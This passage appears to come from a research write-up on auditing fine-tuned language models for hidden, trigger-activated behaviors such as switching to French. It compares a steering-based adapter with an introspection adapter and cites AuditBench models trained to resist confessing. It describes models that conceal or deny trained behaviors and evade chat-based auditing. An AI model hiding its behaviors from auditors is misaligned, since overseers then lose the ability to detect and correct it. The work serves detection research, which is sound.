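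They estimate the behavior direction by running the fine-tuned model on up to 500 of its own training prompts and the same number of neutral prompts. At each of eight layers they record the state at the last token before the response, and subtract one average from the other:

v = average state on training prompts − average state on neutral prompts

Pushing a model along v can make it perform the behavior instead of describing it. Kutsyk and Zieliński therefore use a second direction, s, built from 168 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response describes a trait in English, such as speaking a certain language, and the other displays it by answering in that language. The average difference between the two kinds of response points from performing toward describing. None of the pairs involve French, which is the language used in two of the test behaviors.

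The adapter then trains on a loss with three parts:

L = L_text + L_align + 10·L_stable

L_align = average over layers of max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v))

L_stable = average over layers of max(0, τ − cos(h, s))

The first part trains the model to begin its answers to 37 general questions with open-ended phrases such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that, in some replies, I". The second part penalizes the model when the cosine between its state h and the behavior direction is below 0.2. At a cosine of 0.05, for example, the penalty is 0.15. The third part works the same way for the describing direction, with a separate threshold τ for each layer.

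Unlike an introspection adapter, this one is trained without descriptions of any behavior, so it can't have learned to match traces with descriptions from labeled examples. That makes it harder to call the adapter a translator. But the researchers locate the trace by subtraction and train the adapter to activate it, so the model doesn't have to identify what fine-tuning changed.

### The comparison on eight models

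The test covered seven hidden behaviors in Qwen3-14B and one model with no hidden behavior. Each model answered 100 general questions about itself, five times each. A question counted as a hit if at least one of the five answers described the target behavior. The average hit rate was 0.66 with SAR and 0.39 with the introspection adapter.

The introspection adapter's results varied widely. It scored 1.00 on French phrases and on answers formatted like a computer terminal. On a model that switches to French after a trigger, it scored 0.00, while SAR scored 0.90. On that model and one other, at least 99% of the introspection adapter's answers described behaviors the model didn't have. When the adapter failed, it seldom gave vague or ordinary answers.

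Across all eight models, 59% of the introspection adapter's answers were such hallucinations, compared with 29% for SAR. Kutsyk and Zieliński say their method roughly halves the rate, but independent human raters found that SAR reduced it by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.7.

SAR uses the audited model's training data and the introspection adapter does not, so the comparison is uneven. The scoring is also lenient. A third method, which has a second adapter review the model's answers, scored 44 hits out of 100 on the French-switching model, although none of the reviews counted as hits mentioned French. When the researchers required the word "French" or "France", 85 of SAR's 90 hits remained.

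Neither adapter reliably makes the model report what triggers a behavior. The model may correctly report that it switches to French but give a made-up trigger, such as a greeting in Spanish. We would expect this if the adapters work by activating the behavior, because the behavior's representation need not contain its trigger.

### Which parts of the method matter

Kutsyk and Zieliński removed one part of the loss at a time on the French-switching model to find out what produces the reports. In the table, a report is clean if it describes the behavior in English. All figures come from the same training step, and they are lower than the headline results, which use the best checkpoint.

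| Version of SAR | Clean reports | Answers in French (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 16.6% | 7 |
| Without the behavior direction | 4.8% | 1 |
| Without the text loss | 0% | 498 |
| Without the describing direction | 5.2% | 0 |
| Random direction in place of the behavior direction | 0% | 0 |

The random directions had the same lengths as the real ones and the same angles between layers, so the reports depend on where the behavior direction points. The drop from 16.6% to 4.8% is less convincing because small changes in the settings had effects just as large. Lowering the alignment target from 0.2 to 0.15 cut the rate to 1.8%, and raising the target to 0.3 increased the rate to 35.2%. With so much variation, one run per version isn't enough to measure how much the behavior direction contributes.

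The random direction is also a weak control, since it may put the model in a meaningless state. A stricter control would train the adapter on a model that never learned to switch languages, using the direction from the French-switching model. If that model then reported that it switches to French, the adapter would be making models talk about whatever concept the researchers activate, as injecting a "bread" vector can make a model talk about bread.

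Steering along the behavior direction without training an adapter gave a clean report on only 8% of the prompts in its best configuration, compared with 89% for SAR. Stronger steering made the model answer almost entirely in French, and in one case it denied, in French, that it had any unusual characteristics. Adding a cap based on the describing direction made the model answer in English again but did not restore the reports.

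By contrast, a single vector was enough to change how a model described itself on risk. This may be because "Risk or safety?" lists the possible answers, while a general question requires the model to decide to reveal something and then find words for it. The text loss trains SAR to begin such an answer, but steering involves no similar training.

If the behavior direction has to be active during the report, unaided models may fail to report their behaviors because most of these behaviors depend on a trigger that a general question doesn't contain. The shared account gives the same explanation for backdoored models. The adapter makes the model's report depend on the behavior's representation, so SAR can show that the model is able to put that representation into words, but not that unaided reports depend on it. Researchers could check whether they do by comparing how active the direction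 is in unaided models that report their behavior and in those that don't.

### Do the reports go beyond the training data?

SAR has access to the fine-tuning data, so its reports might describe the data and not the model. Kutsyk and Zieliński's own analysis shows how this could happen. They split the behavior direction into three parts:

v = Δ_task − Δ_neutral + δ_prompt

The first two are the changes that fine-tuning made to the model's states on training prompts and on neutral prompts. The third is the difference between the original model's states on the two kinds of prompt. Recipe requests and general questions produce different states even before fine-tuning, so some of v may reflect only the subject of the data.

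They tested for this by training a SAR adapter at five points in the French-switching model's training. They measured how well the model had learned the behavior by how much more French its answers were with the trigger than without it. At steps 10 and 100, this measure was 0.00 and 0.26, and the adapter got hits on at most 8% of the questions. From step 120 on, the measure was at least 0.70 and the hit rate was above 50%. The data were the same throughout, so they can't explain the rise on their own.

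This is close to a test that could rule out reports based only on training examples, because the early checkpoints had seen such examples without learning the behavior. But it covers only one behavior, and the final model revealed its French-switching on 27% of the questions even without an adapter. Shenoy and colleagues' training set would allow a larger test, because some of their models never showed the behavior they were trained on. If an introspection adapter still makes new models of this kind report the trained behavior, the reports reflect traces of training rather than an actual tendency to behave that way.

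A second test measured whether the reports describe how a behavior generalizes. One model was trained only on false answers to trivia questions and then gave false answers more widely. Its answers with SAR included statements like "I tend to say things that are not true". A language model classified 420 of the 500 SAR answers as correct and broad, meaning that they named a general tendency, but none of the introspection adapter's answers. Human raters agreed with only about 30% of the "broad" labels they checked. Someone who had read the false trivia answers could also easily have written the quoted sentence.

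A model trained to name former German cities provides a better test. Its data contain only numbers and place names, such as Danzig, but after training it brings up German nationalism and Nazi-era history. Here SAR produced only 13 broad reports and the introspection adapter 37. The introspection adapter had no access to the German-cities data, so it couldn't have based its reports on reading them. SAR's low score may be partly due to how it finds the behavior direction. The German theme had spread to the model's states on neutral prompts, so subtracting those states removed some of the signal. Kutsyk and Zieliński took the neutral average from the original model to reduce this problem, and the 13 reports come from that corrected version.

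### Traces that outside tools can read

An adapter's success shows that fine-tuning leaves enough information in a model to describe the new behavior. Other tools can extract such information without questioning the model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment by Julian Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the training data much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

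AuditBench provides similar examples. One of its behaviors is skepticism toward AI regulation. In the models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the investigator found this behavior through chat in only 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 attempts with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into interpretable features, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. These tools often failed on other models, but their successes show that a trace of a behavior can be readable even when the model doesn't report it.

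Unlike the sparse autoencoder's output, an answer given with a reporting adapter resembles a self-report, because it comes from the audited model in the first person. But the adapter may be doing much the same job as an outside tool. To show that a model uses the trace, researchers would have to take a model that describes its behavior without an adapter, find the direction that a reporting adapter relies on, and ablate it. If the model stopped giving the unaided report while its other answers stayed intact, that would mean the adapter had strengthened a route the model was already using. If the model still gave the report, the adapter would have opened a different route.
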